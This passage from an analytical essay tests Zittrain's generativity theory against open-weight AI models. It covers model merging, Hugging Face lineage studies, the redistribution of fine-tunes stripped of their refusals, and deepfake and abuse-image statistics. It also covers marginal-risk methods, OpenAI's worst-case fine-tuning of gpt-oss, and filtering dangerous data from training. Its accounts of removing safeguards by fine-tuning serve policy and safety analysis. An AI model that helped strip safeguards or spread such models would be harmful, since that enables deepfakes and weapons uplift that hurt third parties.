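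Merging is harder to classify as foreseen or unforeseen than laptop use. Meta's announcement of LLaMA mentions retraining and fine-tuning, but neither it nor the model card mentions combining models. But researchers had studied weight averaging since the 1990s, so this general kind of use was foreseeable, at least for ordinary merging. Frankenmerging is the strongest candidate for an unanticipated use. Goddard and colleagues present it as a new method, and hobbyists' experiments made it popular.

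People have found further uses for both merging and its tools. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) describes joining layers from a base model to layers from its chat version, with no further training, to balance variety against quality in the output. *LLMTailor* (2026) extends MergeKit to assemble the saved files that developers need to resume an interrupted training run. This use goes beyond the new merging methods that MergeKit's developers had invited outsiders to add.

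### Undoing a developer's censorship

DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and users soon found that it avoided subjects the Chinese government suppresses, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, describes how the AI search company Perplexity created its own version of R1, fine-tuned to remove this censorship.

It is unclear how thoroughly this worked. Stanley explains that much depends on how DeepSeek introduced the censorship. If it trained R1 not to discuss things the model had already learned, more training might undo that. There would be much less to recover if DeepSeek had removed the material from the original training data.

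R1's licence allows any modification, so Perplexity had permission in advance, but such broad permission isn't evidence that anyone foresaw this particular use. This kind of use was still foreseeable, because developers already fine-tuned models to change which questions they would answer, and a politically sensitive restriction was an obvious target. The case is notable mainly because an outsider reversed a deliberate decision by R1's developer. The same technique can remove refusals that protect the public.

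All three cases fit Zittrain's 2006 definition, which refers to "unprompted" change, better than his 2008 one, which refers to "unanticipated" change. Meta didn't ask hobbyists to put LLaMA on a phone, and DeepSeek didn't ask Perplexity to undo its censorship. But apart from Frankenmerging, the changes were not very hard to anticipate. These examples are well known and may not be typical of what outsiders do.

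### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied outsiders' work on a much larger scale in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. They collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing them. Each record includes labels for details such as the model's task, language and licence. A label can also identify the parent model and whether the new one is a fine-tune, an adapter, a compressed copy or a merge.

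The researchers used these labels to draw family trees. If the veterinary college labelled Heron-Vet as a fine-tune of Heron, for example, the researchers would draw an arrow from Heron to Heron-Vet, and another from Heron-Vet to the hobbyist's compressed copy. Merged models have more than one parent, so a family that includes them is a network rather than a tree. If an uploader leaves out the parent's name, the connection is missing.

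One of their examples is Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. Its family tree contains the original model and 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen of the derivatives were made directly from the original, of which thirteen were compressed copies and five were fine-tunes. Only two of those fine-tunes had derivatives of their own. Some other families run to nearly forty generations, but many consist mostly of derivatives made directly from one popular model.

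#### Why siblings resemble each other

Laufer and colleagues then treated the labels as a kind of DNA and measured how similar related models were, giving rare terms more weight than common ones. In this comparison, which used only fine-tunes, members of the same family were more alike than random pairs, as one would expect. But two fine-tunes of the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than to the parent.

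Random changes would not produce this pattern, which suggests that many people who have never been in contact are changing models in the same direction. Suppose a parent has twenty labels and each of two children changes a different two. Each child shares eighteen labels with the parent, but the children share only sixteen with each other. If both children make the same two changes, say from "multilingual" to "English" and from one licence to another, each still shares eighteen labels with the parent, but the children share all twenty with each other.

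This is evidence about labels, and two models with identical labels may behave quite differently. Some of the resemblance could also come from software that fills in the same details for everyone. About 30 per cent of derivatives had model cards whose wording showed that the cards were automatically generated. On average, derivatives' cards were about half as long as those of the models they were built from, which makes it harder for the next person to learn what a model does.

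The languages also drifted strongly towards English. Large base models often list many languages, while their descendants tend to list only one or a few. Open weights would let the Ethiopian clinics retrain Heron in Tigrinya, but doing so would go against the overall trend on Hugging Face.

#### Licences become looser

The child model's licence also differed from its parent's in about 48,000 of 320,065 pairs (14.98 per cent). The researchers arranged the twenty most common licences in the order that best matched the direction of these changes, and 84 per cent of the changes followed it. The order runs broadly from commercial or otherwise restrictive licences to permissive ones and "copyleft" licences, which let people share altered versions if they keep the same terms.

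Some of these changes appear to conflict with the parent model's licence. Google's Gemma licence restricts certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same agreement. When uploaders changed the licence on Gemma derivatives, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such restrictions. Other uploaders took models licensed only for non-commercial use and released derivatives under licences that allow commercial use.

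Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Some uploaders may also be careless, choosing a familiar licence without reading the parent model's. Either way, a new label doesn't by itself cancel the original terms, so someone who relies on it may be breaking a licence they have never seen.

#### Few text models become image models

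Text models rarely gained the ability to interpret pictures through fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning does not often lead to new kinds of model. Using the same Hugging Face data, Cebrian (2026) found in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* that only 50 (0.218 per cent) of 22,928 recorded fine-tunes of text-generating models became image-and-text models. The rate for merges was lower still, at 12 in 11,594.

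Of the image-and-text models recorded as fine-tunes of another model, 94.5 per cent had a parent that was also an image-and-text model, and almost half of those came from three popular parents. Cebrian compares this with the founder effect in biology, in which a few individuals start a new population and pass on their traits to much of it.

The records probably understate the contribution of text models. About 60 per cent of image-and-text models have no recorded parent, and Cebrian notes that many such models are built around an existing text model. But adding vision takes image data and new components, which few hobbyists can produce. Outsiders seem to specialise existing kinds of model far more often than they create new ones.

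### Does volume mean novelty?

The number of models keeps growing quickly. *Spanner* (2026) reports 3,265,679 on Hugging Face on November 23, 2026, about 1.4 million more than Laufer and colleagues found in their July 2025 snapshot. Only 441,895 were labeled for text generation. The total doesn't distinguish copies from new inventions, so thirteen compressed copies of Granite raise it as much as thirteen new inventions would.

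*The Remixing Dilemma* (Hill and Monroy-Hernández, 2015) directly examines the relation between volume and novelty, using hypotheses drawn partly from Zittrain. The data came from Scratch, a website where young people make games and animations by snapping together blocks of code. Anyone can remix a project by downloading it, changing it and sharing the result. The researchers followed 536,245 projects from 2010 for a year each. They measured generativity by whether and how often other users remixed a project, and originality by how many blocks would have to change to turn the original into the remix.

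Only 7 per cent of the projects were remixed within the year. The odds were 2.2 times higher for projects that were already remixes, but the changes were smaller. A remix of a remix differed from its source by an estimated 24 blocks, compared with 41 for a remix of an otherwise similar original project. People also made smaller changes when remixing the work of well-known authors. These remixes differed from their source by an estimated 32 blocks for authors near the top of the range of past views, compared with 44 for those near the bottom. Hill and Monroy-Hernández concluded that the features that encourage people to reuse something may lead to less original results.

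Zittrain's own idea received weaker support. He argued that generative systems succeed partly because their designers leave most of the details to others, which he called the "Principle of Procrastination". The researchers took this to mean that moderately simple projects would attract the most remixes. Instead, the likelihood of a remix rose with complexity up to about the 95th percentile, then levelled off. More complex projects also received more extensive changes, so complexity didn't involve the same trade-off. The researchers acknowledged that the number of blocks may be a poor measure of how unfinished a project is.

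Scratch is very different from AI. Half of its new users were 13 or younger, and the study compared projects on a single platform, whereas Zittrain mostly compared whole technologies. The researchers also found only associations, so they can't say whether making an author more prominent would cause people to change less. Even so, the pattern is consistent with Hugging Face, where popular models have many similar descendants.

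Their measure of originality wouldn't work for weights. Compressing Heron changes nearly every stored number without giving it any new ability, while an adapter with less than one per cent as many numbers could make it much better at diagnosing disease in cattle. A better measure would compare what the models can do, but nobody can run thorough tests on millions of them.

Unoriginal copies can also be very useful. Gerganov's four-bit version of LLaMA had no new capabilities and was slightly less accurate than Meta's, but it let people experiment at home. In Zittrain's terms, compression improves accessibility, which may lead to more original work. The trade-off on Scratch concerns the average remix, so a technology that produces mostly dull copies could still produce more good ideas in total than one that nobody copies.

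### What repository counts miss

Counts on Hugging Face are weak evidence of private use. If a hospital downloads a model, fine-tunes it on patients' records and keeps the result on its own computers, the new model won't appear in any family tree of models. Neither will an app built on unchanged weights. The public data can't show whether the most inventive work is private or whether most private users only summarise documents.

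The counts also include many models that may have no users. A student can upload a practice model, never open it again, and still add one to the total. Downloads are a somewhat better guide, but software can download the same file repeatedly without anyone looking at the result. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data was a detector of explicit images, which is useful, but its download count doesn't measure how many people relied on it or how well it served them. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely studied systematically what users write about the models they try.

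Missing records affect the family trees as well. *modelDNA* (2026) points out that naming a parent is optional on Hugging Face and that nobody verifies the answer. It cites an earlier finding that more than 60 per cent of models have no documented parent. Some of these are new, but others are derivatives whose makers didn't say so. Licence labels are often missing too. *When Models Meet Users* cites an earlier study of 159,000 models in which only 32 per cent had one.

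Finally, a count of models leaves out the tools that people use to run and change them. The 3.3 million total excludes llama.cpp and MergeKit, although thousands of the models in it exist because of MergeKit.

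## How does misuse spread, and why do withdrawn models persist?

Harmful versions of open-weight models spread through the same websites, file formats and volunteers as useful ones. People who download a model can remove its safeguards and share the altered file like any other. Deleting that file does not remove the copies other people have made. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, summarises a similar warning from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

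### Shared channels

Suppose the hobbyist who compressed Heron-Vet now runs a program that automatically shrinks every new version of Heron to fit on a laptop. One week it converts the veterinary model, a Swahili model, and a third version whose maker has removed the refusals. The program converts all three the same way, because it rounds a model's numbers regardless of what the model will do with them. The hobbyist may not know that the third version is different.

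Something similar happens on Hugging Face, where the security research firm 10a Labs traced models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed (*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 2026). The researchers searched for 55 keywords, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 makers they already knew to be prolific. Their search covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 17,727 candidate repositories, the pages that hold a published model or dataset.

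A language model then sorted the candidates and rejected about 30 per cent as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original models without safeguards and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies per original. The researchers also found 547 merges and 178 datasets that they considered malicious.

At least 1,055 accounts had published originals and at least 1,011 had published compressed copies, but only 24 per cent of the accounts that published originals also published copies. 10a Labs saw no sign that the two groups had explicitly coordinated. Those who made copies used whatever the original publishers had posted publicly, as they would with any other model.

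Three accounts produced 52 per cent of the copies. The largest takes requests from the public, and its request page has about 3,000 discussions. By the researchers' count, models without safeguards made up 80 per cent of its output, but only 6 per cent of the output of the third-largest account, which converts models of many kinds. A rule against compressing models would therefore affect much ordinary work.

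Businesses use these channels too. One company that sells access to AI models commissioned an unrestricted model from a prolific independent maker. Volunteers, including some who also convert hobbyists' models, published 73 more copies of it.

The researchers also searched GitHub, a website for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended models without safeguards. General chatbots made up 37 per cent, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 per cent each. The researchers classed 25 per cent of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning they were for purposes such as fraud or hacking. They called the other 75 per cent ambiguous, because people could use them for either legitimate or harmful purposes.

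Developers built some of the malicious applications by taking a model already in circulation and adding instructions, a user interface and connections to other software, without specially training a model. The farmers' app based on Heron-Vet was built the same way.

### Why deletion leaves the copies

When Hugging Face or a model's maker deletes a repository, people can no longer download the model from that page. Compressed copies, usually in other people's accounts, still work because each is a complete file that runs without the original. An adapter published alone needs its base model, but many people may already have that.

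Suppose someone posts a version of Heron without safeguards on Monday. By Friday, two other accounts have published compressed copies, and 300 people have downloaded at least one version. Hugging Face deletes the original on Saturday, but the two copies stay up until the site finds them too. That may be difficult if they have new names and their uploaders didn't record which model they came from. Even if the site finds both, the 300 people still have the model on their own computers, and any of them can upload it again elsewhere.

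If the model had been hosted, the provider could have solved the problem on Saturday by deleting one set of altered weights from its own servers, much as EchoStar could have disabled its customers' recorders remotely.

Deletion may work better for obscure models. The average of 2.4 copies per original is inflated by one maker, whose 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies by other people, or more than nine each. Without that maker, the average falls to about 1.9, and some originals may have no public copies. Deleting one of those soon after it appears could keep it out of general circulation.

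One of the three largest copying accounts, which had produced 936 (11 per cent) of the compressed copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs says that these models persist as further copies elsewhere, but doesn't say how many. Copying makes survival likely, especially for popular models, but this case doesn't show how much harder the models became to find.

Ease of use probably matters more to application developers than the number of surviving files. On GitHub, new applications of this kind rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before a surge in the number of original models, at about the time that a service for installing models with one command became well established. A single family of models, available through that service by default, was used in 30 per cent of the applications. The timing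 suggests that a copy of a model can survive on an obscure page without many people using it, though it doesn't prove that the service caused the growth.

A model from 2024 keeps its abilities, but old copies also become less attractive because people who want the best available model will move to newer ones. Someone then has to remove the newer models' safeguards and make new copies. Withdrawing a model can't undo its spread, but action against the people and services that distribute models could still affect what happens to the next one.

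### Repositories are not harms

These figures are not counts of victims or crimes. A repository may be an abandoned experiment, and several repositories can contain the same weights. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) in total, an average of seven each. A few applications were much more popular, so most of them probably had very little public following, but star counts don't measure how much damage one determined user could do.

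People also have legitimate reasons to remove restrictions. Perplexity did it to undo political censorship in DeepSeek's R1. A novelist may want a model that will write a convincing murderer, and a security tester may need one that will discuss attacks on a client's network. 10a Labs points out that the developers of ambiguous applications deliberately chose models without safeguards, but that choice alone doesn't show what they intended to do.

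The sorting could also be wrong. The researchers used a single pass by one language model, had no human check the results, and did not measure the error rate. Even a fairly accurate classifier can seriously overcount a minority category. Suppose, for illustration, that only 300 of the 1,643 applications were malicious and that the classifier sorted 90 per cent of each kind correctly. It would correctly flag 270 malicious applications and wrongly flag about 134 others. The total of 404 would be close to the reported 411, but a third of the flagged applications would not be malicious.

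Other errors would make the totals too low. Keyword searches are more likely to find models whose makers advertise what they have done. The study also left out private repositories, direct downloads from other sites, and the Chinese platforms ModelScope and Gitee. GitHub's limit on search results cut off some searches in Asian languages.

A separate 2025 study by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, found 8,608 models of this kind and tested how they responded to unsafe requests. They complied with 74.1 per cent. These results support the finding that many such models are in circulation and that the changes often work. However, a model labelled as unrestricted may still refuse about a quarter of unsafe requests.

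### Deepfakes and images of child abuse

The victims are easier to identify when people misuse image models. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute studied downloadable versions of image models that people had adapted to produce deepfakes, which here means fake images of identifiable people made without their consent. They examined the public records of thousands of models on two popular sites. In their press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, they reported nearly 35,000 such versions on one site.

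People had downloaded the models almost 15 million times since 2022, according to *Researchers*, an article from the security professionals' association ASIS International. That is an average of roughly 430 downloads per version. Ninety-six per cent of the models targeted identifiable women, including celebrities.

The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC explains in its summary, also titled *Deepfakes on Demand*, that the Oxford researchers worked from the models' names, descriptions and tags. Many of these indicated that the models were meant for creating intimate images, although the sites' terms of service prohibited this. Such records can't show how many images people made. Some downloads may have led to none, while one downloaded model can produce an unlimited number. The figures are therefore better evidence of how easily people could obtain the means of abuse than of how much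 abuse occurred.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds images of child sexual abuse and works to have them removed, assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that this was 40 per cent more than the 4,512 the IWF assessed in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98 per cent of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex. Most of the images showed children aged seven to thirteen, but the IWF also found images of children under two.

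Those figures cover only still images. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), the IWF reports 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. The report also describes how offenders can use photographs of real abuse to make new material, which victimises the survivors again. AI-generated material is still a small proportion of all the abuse imagery the IWF deals with.

Children in the UK are also reporting suspected fake sexual images of themselves. Report Remove, a service that helps them get such images taken down, received 420 of these reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of the images may have been made with ordinary image editing rather than AI.

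The increase in the IWF's totals is strong evidence of a growing problem with AI-generated imagery, though it may partly reflect more searching, since the totals depend on what people report and where analysts look. The totals also do not separate images made with open-weight models from those made with hosted services, so they can't show how much of the growth comes from downloadable weights. The Oxford study provides more direct evidence about downloadable models, though mainly about images of adult women.

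### Armed groups: documented use and warnings

There is much less evidence about armed groups. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) warned in November 2026 of a growing risk that open-source AI will spread to malicious groups outside state control. Lopez Conte (2026) adds in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* that policy has not kept pace with innovation.

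UNIDIR had begun studying the problem the previous year. In *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), it called the risks "relatively underexplored" and complained that people often reduced them to autonomous weapons falling into the wrong hands. It planned one case study of commercial drones converted for combat and another of malicious uses of language models, including open-source ones. It separated the two because a group needs different equipment and skills to obtain armed drones than to obtain a language model. The plan was not evidence that armed groups had already used such models.

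Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram has integrated AI into combat and everyday operations. But an armed group can use a hosted chatbot as well as a downloaded model, so this doesn't by itself show that open weights made it possible.

*Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that the organisation Tech Against Terrorism tested what 27 models would provide to a would-be attacker. Researchers sent the models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases and judged 32 per cent of the answers usable. The test doesn't show that terrorists asked for the same things, or that the answers would have helped them carry out an attack. The article contrasts newer fears about attack planning with extremist groups' use of AI for propaganda in recent years.

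In a study of the Islamic State published by the Hudson Institute, Broekaret and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst possible outcomes more severe but only moderately worsens more likely ones, such as propaganda and operational planning. They add that small gains in efficiency can accumulate. They regard open-source models as a difficult problem for counterterrorism agencies, but their conclusion covers all kinds of AI. These examples don't settle what open weights might contribute to biological or cyber attacks.

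### How well the theory fits

Zittrain's theory explains the makers of these models quite well. There were more than a thousand of them, and their work entered general circulation without anyone needing to organise them. Most worked on a small scale. In the 10a Labs study, 61 per cent had published only one original, though 22 accounts made 31 per cent of the originals.

Ease of mastery and transferability mattered too. After free software automated much of the work in late 2025, new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338, and the number of makers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Most users of a finished model don't need to know how its maker altered it.

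The theory explains less well why so much of the copying depends on three accounts. People with suitable PCs could run Trumpet Winsock as Peter Tattam released it, but someone often has to convert a large model before it will fit on a home computer. A few people have automated this conversion for everyone else. Zittrain did allow that a small group of skilled people could make a difficult technology useful to many others, but his emphasis on broad participation would not lead readers to expect such heavy reliance on so few.

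10a Labs calls these redistributors the ecosystem's "narrowest point" and suggests that changes there would affect more copies than action against individual makers. Hosts or payment firms might be able to act there. But concentration doesn't prove that the three accounts are indispensable. The necessary software is widely available, and other volunteers might take over if these accounts stopped. One of them did later disappear, which could have been a useful test, but the study had already collected its data.

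Most of this misuse is also hard to call unforeseen. Under the test applied earlier to laptop use and merging, a use counts as named in advance if the release documents prohibit it. Many developers also train their models to refuse particular kinds of harmful request, which requires anticipating those requests. The sites that hosted the deepfake models had rules against intimate images made without consent. Britain made it an offence to adapt a model to produce child abuse images after people had begun doing so, but such images were already illegal.

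The misuse therefore fits Zittrain's 2006 definition better than his 2008 one, as do laptop use and most merging. This weakens the 2008 definition more than it weakens his account of abuse, because his argument that openness lets in harmful contributions holds even if everyone can predict them.

A more serious difficulty is that misuse of open models can harm people who don't use them. In Zittrain's sequence, viruses and spam harm the owners of open PCs, who then look for safer products. A woman whose face appears in a deepfake may never have used an image model, and she can't protect herself by choosing a closed one. The person who downloaded the model got what they wanted and has no reason to switch. Pressure to restrict such models therefore has to come mostly from victims, the public and governments, rather than from dissatisfied users.

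## Does the case for openness hold when misuse could cause physical harm?

Zittrain's case for openness holds only in part for models that could help people make weapons. He thought computing deserved more openness than chemistry because its worst harms are less physical, and because people can identify the harmful uses and deal with them one by one. A model that helps someone produce a dangerous virus would undermine the first reason. Releasing its weights would undermine the second, because nobody can add a new restriction to copies that people already have. The case for releasing such a model therefore depends largely on how much danger the release adds to what already exists, and on what developers can remove from the model beforehand.

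### The chemistry set

Near the end of *The Generative Internet*, Zittrain imagined a highly generative chemistry set for children. Its chemicals could do many jobs, small quantities could have big effects, and children could easily learn to use it. But an accident could endanger the child or the whole neighbourhood, and the more generative the set, the more damage a malicious owner could do. He thought the same was true of gene-splicing kits, atom smashers and many power tools.

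He then asked how much generativity a technology can keep once people make concessions to its dangers. His argument that computing can keep more than chemistry has four premises:

1. The worst misuse of computers, such as fraud, defamation and invasion of privacy, is less physical than the misuse of explosives or germs.
2. Good uses of computing are hard to list in advance, while those of the physical sciences may be much easier to identify. Restricting computing would therefore sacrifice more.
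3. The truly harmful uses of computing are known exceptions.
4. Narrow measures can largely prevent or put right those harms without closing the whole technology.

Zittrain didn't present this as a case for unlimited openness. He acknowledged that some scholars reject the idea that non-physical harm is always less serious than physical harm. He also wrote that the "it's only bits" intuition had become less convincing now that the Internet was no longer experimental.

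Language models blur Zittrain's distinction, because they are computing products that can give advice about chemistry and biology. If a model enables someone to make a pathogen they couldn't otherwise make, its worst misuse could cause physical harm, as with a gene-splicing kit. But the user still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and other people may be able to intervene while the user is trying to acquire or use them. Cyber attacks are an intermediate case. Most steal money or data, but one that shuts down a hospital can injure patients.

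The premise about unforeseen good uses holds up best against the risk of physical harm. Nobody could list everything people might do with Heron, the hypothetical open-weight model from earlier sections, and banning its release would prevent the Tigrinya version along with any dangerous one.

It is less clear that harmful uses are exceptions that people can pick out. Developers often name them in usage policies, but even a provider that reads every request can't always tell harmful uses from legitimate ones. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may ask the same question about a virus, and a bank's security team looks for the same software flaws as a thief.

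The premise about narrow measures is hardest to defend for open weights. A hosted provider can block one kind of request and leave the rest of the service alone. When the weights are public, people can strip out the refusals, and thousands of models on Hugging Face have had them removed. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, explains that a model's capability limits how much it could help an attacker, while its guardrails affect how much it will share. Since people can probably remove the guardrails from any open-weight model, its capability matters more. A death also can't be remedied afterwards, whereas a bank can refund a victim of fraud.

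### Measuring what a release adds

A dangerous model may add little risk if people can already get the same help elsewhere. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step method for estimating this added, or marginal, risk. One of its examples was using AI to search for security flaws in software.

| Step | What the analyst asks | Answer for software flaws in early 2024 |
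|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how? | Lone hackers, small groups or states would search for flaws automatically. |
| Existing risk | How serious is the threat without open models? | Attackers already have automated tools, and need only one flaw that works. |
| Existing defences | What already protects people? | Defenders use similar tools, pay outsiders to report flaws, and protect systems in layers. |
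| Marginal risk | What evidence is there that open models make things worse? | The researchers knew of no successful malicious use of open models for this purpose. |
| New defences | How easily could defenders respond? | Language models can also help defenders to test software and analyse malicious code. |
| Uncertainty | What does the analysis assume? | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools, and will invest in using them. |

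They concluded that the marginal risk was low in this case but reached the opposite conclusion about fake intimate images. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but open models let people without expertise produce them, and people could fine-tune the models to depict a particular person. The models ran on ordinary laptops and even phones, so limiting their spread was generally not feasible.

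Kapoor and colleagues also found that six of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked left part of the analysis incomplete. In biosecurity, for example, researchers showed that open models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but the same information was on the Internet. Two studies from 2024 found that language models didn't significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack. The danger could still be real, but an incomplete study couldn't show by itself that open models increased it.

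The method doesn't weigh benefits against risks, so it can't show whether a model should be released. As Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged, it also leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of. This omission is a problem for a generative technology, which Zittrain's theory suggests will be used in ways nobody anticipated.

### Monitoring instead of restriction

The US government adopted similar reasoning in 2024. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had called for a report on models with widely available weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published it the following July. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones.

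NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it, and prepare to act, possibly by restricting access to some models. Officials would support research on risky models, set thresholds for concern, and measure how long open models took to catch up with closed ones.

NTIA acknowledged that under its plan, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after someone had developed or released a model with the dangerous ability. Monitoring works best when people can reverse a mistake, but they can't recall weights once they are released.

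President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the evidence has since become more worrying. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a December 2025 study from the research organisation RAND, in which Brent and McKelvey found that current models could guide users through technical processes needed to develop biological weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyber attacks, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

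Neither finding is a complete estimate of marginal risk. Good guidance doesn't guarantee that a novice will succeed in a laboratory, and Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with GLM-5.3. But the reassuring answers from early 2024 were about much weaker models, so they are poor evidence about a release in late 2026.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI studied the risks of misuse before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight language model, in August 2025. Developers often report how many harmful requests a model refuses, but this reveals little about what the model could do once someone has removed the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore removed the refusals from gpt-oss, as an attacker might, and trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

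They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could improve gpt-oss considerably but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch. They kept the altered weights private.

The researchers compared the altered model with existing ones. Their main closed comparison was OpenAI's o3, in a version that didn't refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known threats. The open-weight comparisons were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

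The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Human experts were still better at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss did worse than o3.

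Refusal rates can mislead, as one test of long written answers about biological threats shows. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but the altered version did better than the human experts.

OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

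Wallace and colleagues did not apply hostile training to the other companies' models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those. This makes the added risk from gpt-oss look larger than it was, but it also means the total risk from open models was higher than the scores suggest. The tests measured answers and performance on simulated tasks, so they couldn't show whether someone would succeed in a real laboratory. They also covered only the training methods available at the time, and anyone who downloaded gpt-oss can apply better methods to it today.

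When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating its hosted product ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry. Open-weight models were below that level partly because they were behind hosted models, and they were likely to catch up.

### What a few months give defenders

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). These figures come from test scores, so a particular dangerous ability may reach open-weight models after a shorter or longer delay.

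Suppose a new hosted model can find a kind of flaw that earlier tools missed, and 10,000 hospital computers have such flaws. Security teams with early access take two months to find them and write repairs. Each month after that, hospitals install the repairs on half of the computers that still need them. The share still exposed when open-weight models catch up is:

share exposed = (1/2)^(lag in months − 2)

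With a lag of six months, one-sixteenth of the computers, or 625, are still exposed. With a lag of three months, half are, or 5,000. Halving the lag leaves eight times as many computers exposed because the first two months are spent preparing repairs. A computer that nobody updates stays exposed however long the lag is.

The calculation assumes that defenders can use the hosted model and attackers can't. Attackers who get around the provider's safeguards don't need to wait for an open-weight version. The same lag also helps defenders less in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer than repairing software.

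A lag gives officials early warning. If a hosted model reaches a dangerous level in January, they can expect a downloadable equivalent by about April, or by July or August if the danger is in cybersecurity. That partly solves NTIA's problem of getting evidence too late, since officials can test the hosted model first. They still need a way to influence the companies that are about to release weights, and some of those companies are in other countries.

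### Open models also help defenders

Defenders can use open-weight models too, for instance to search a hospital's own software for flaws. Kapoor and colleagues point out that outside researchers need weights for several kinds of safety research. *Media Monitor* reports that some experts argue openness can improve safety, comparing open models with open-source software.

This reply is strongest where defenders can act on what they find. Once a software company repairs a flaw, it can send the repair to millions of computers, and each one that installs it is safe from that attack. But attackers can use any flaw that remains, so defenders have to deal with all of them. If models find flaws faster than hospitals can install repairs, giving the same model to everyone could favour attackers for a while, even if it makes software safer in the long run.

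The case for openness is weaker in biology, where knowing how a virus harms people doesn't immediately protect them. Open models may still speed up vaccine research, but trusted laboratories could get much of that benefit through special access to a hosted model. The case for releasing the weights then depends on how many researchers who could contribute would be left out by such an arrangement.

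### When every release looks harmless

Another problem with comparing a new model to existing open models is that each release raises the baseline for the next comparison. Suppose experts rate how much a model would help a novice attacker on a scale from 0 to 100, where ordinary web search rates 20. Each developer agrees to release a model only if it rates no more than 3 points above the highest-rated open-weight model available.

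The first developer releases a model rated 23, the next releases one rated 26, and so on. After ten releases, the best open-weight model is rated 50. All ten developers kept to the rule and could honestly say that they had added little. But a fixed limit of 40, set by the experts, would have blocked the seventh release, rated 41.

The gpt-oss test used both a relative and a fixed standard. Its comparison with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen has the moving-baseline problem, because another developer could now use gpt-oss to justify a slightly more dangerous model. OpenAI's High level is a fixed limit unless the company redefines it. Analysts using Kapoor and colleagues' method can also avoid the problem. They assess existing risks and defences "absent open foundation models", so if they take those words literally, they would compare the tenth release with a world without the previous nine.

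Still, a developer who points to existing models has a reasonable argument. If an equally dangerous model is already on thousands of computers, withholding another one protects few people. A company can use this comparison to judge what difference its own decision makes, but a government also needs a fixed standard to judge whether the whole series of releases is acceptable.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

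With open weights, developers have to take any narrow measures before release. One option is to remove documents about a dangerous subject from the training data. Further training can undo a refusal, as it did with the censorship in DeepSeek's R1, more easily than it can supply knowledge the model never had.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. They then attacked the filtered models by training them on the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times better than existing methods applied after the main training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

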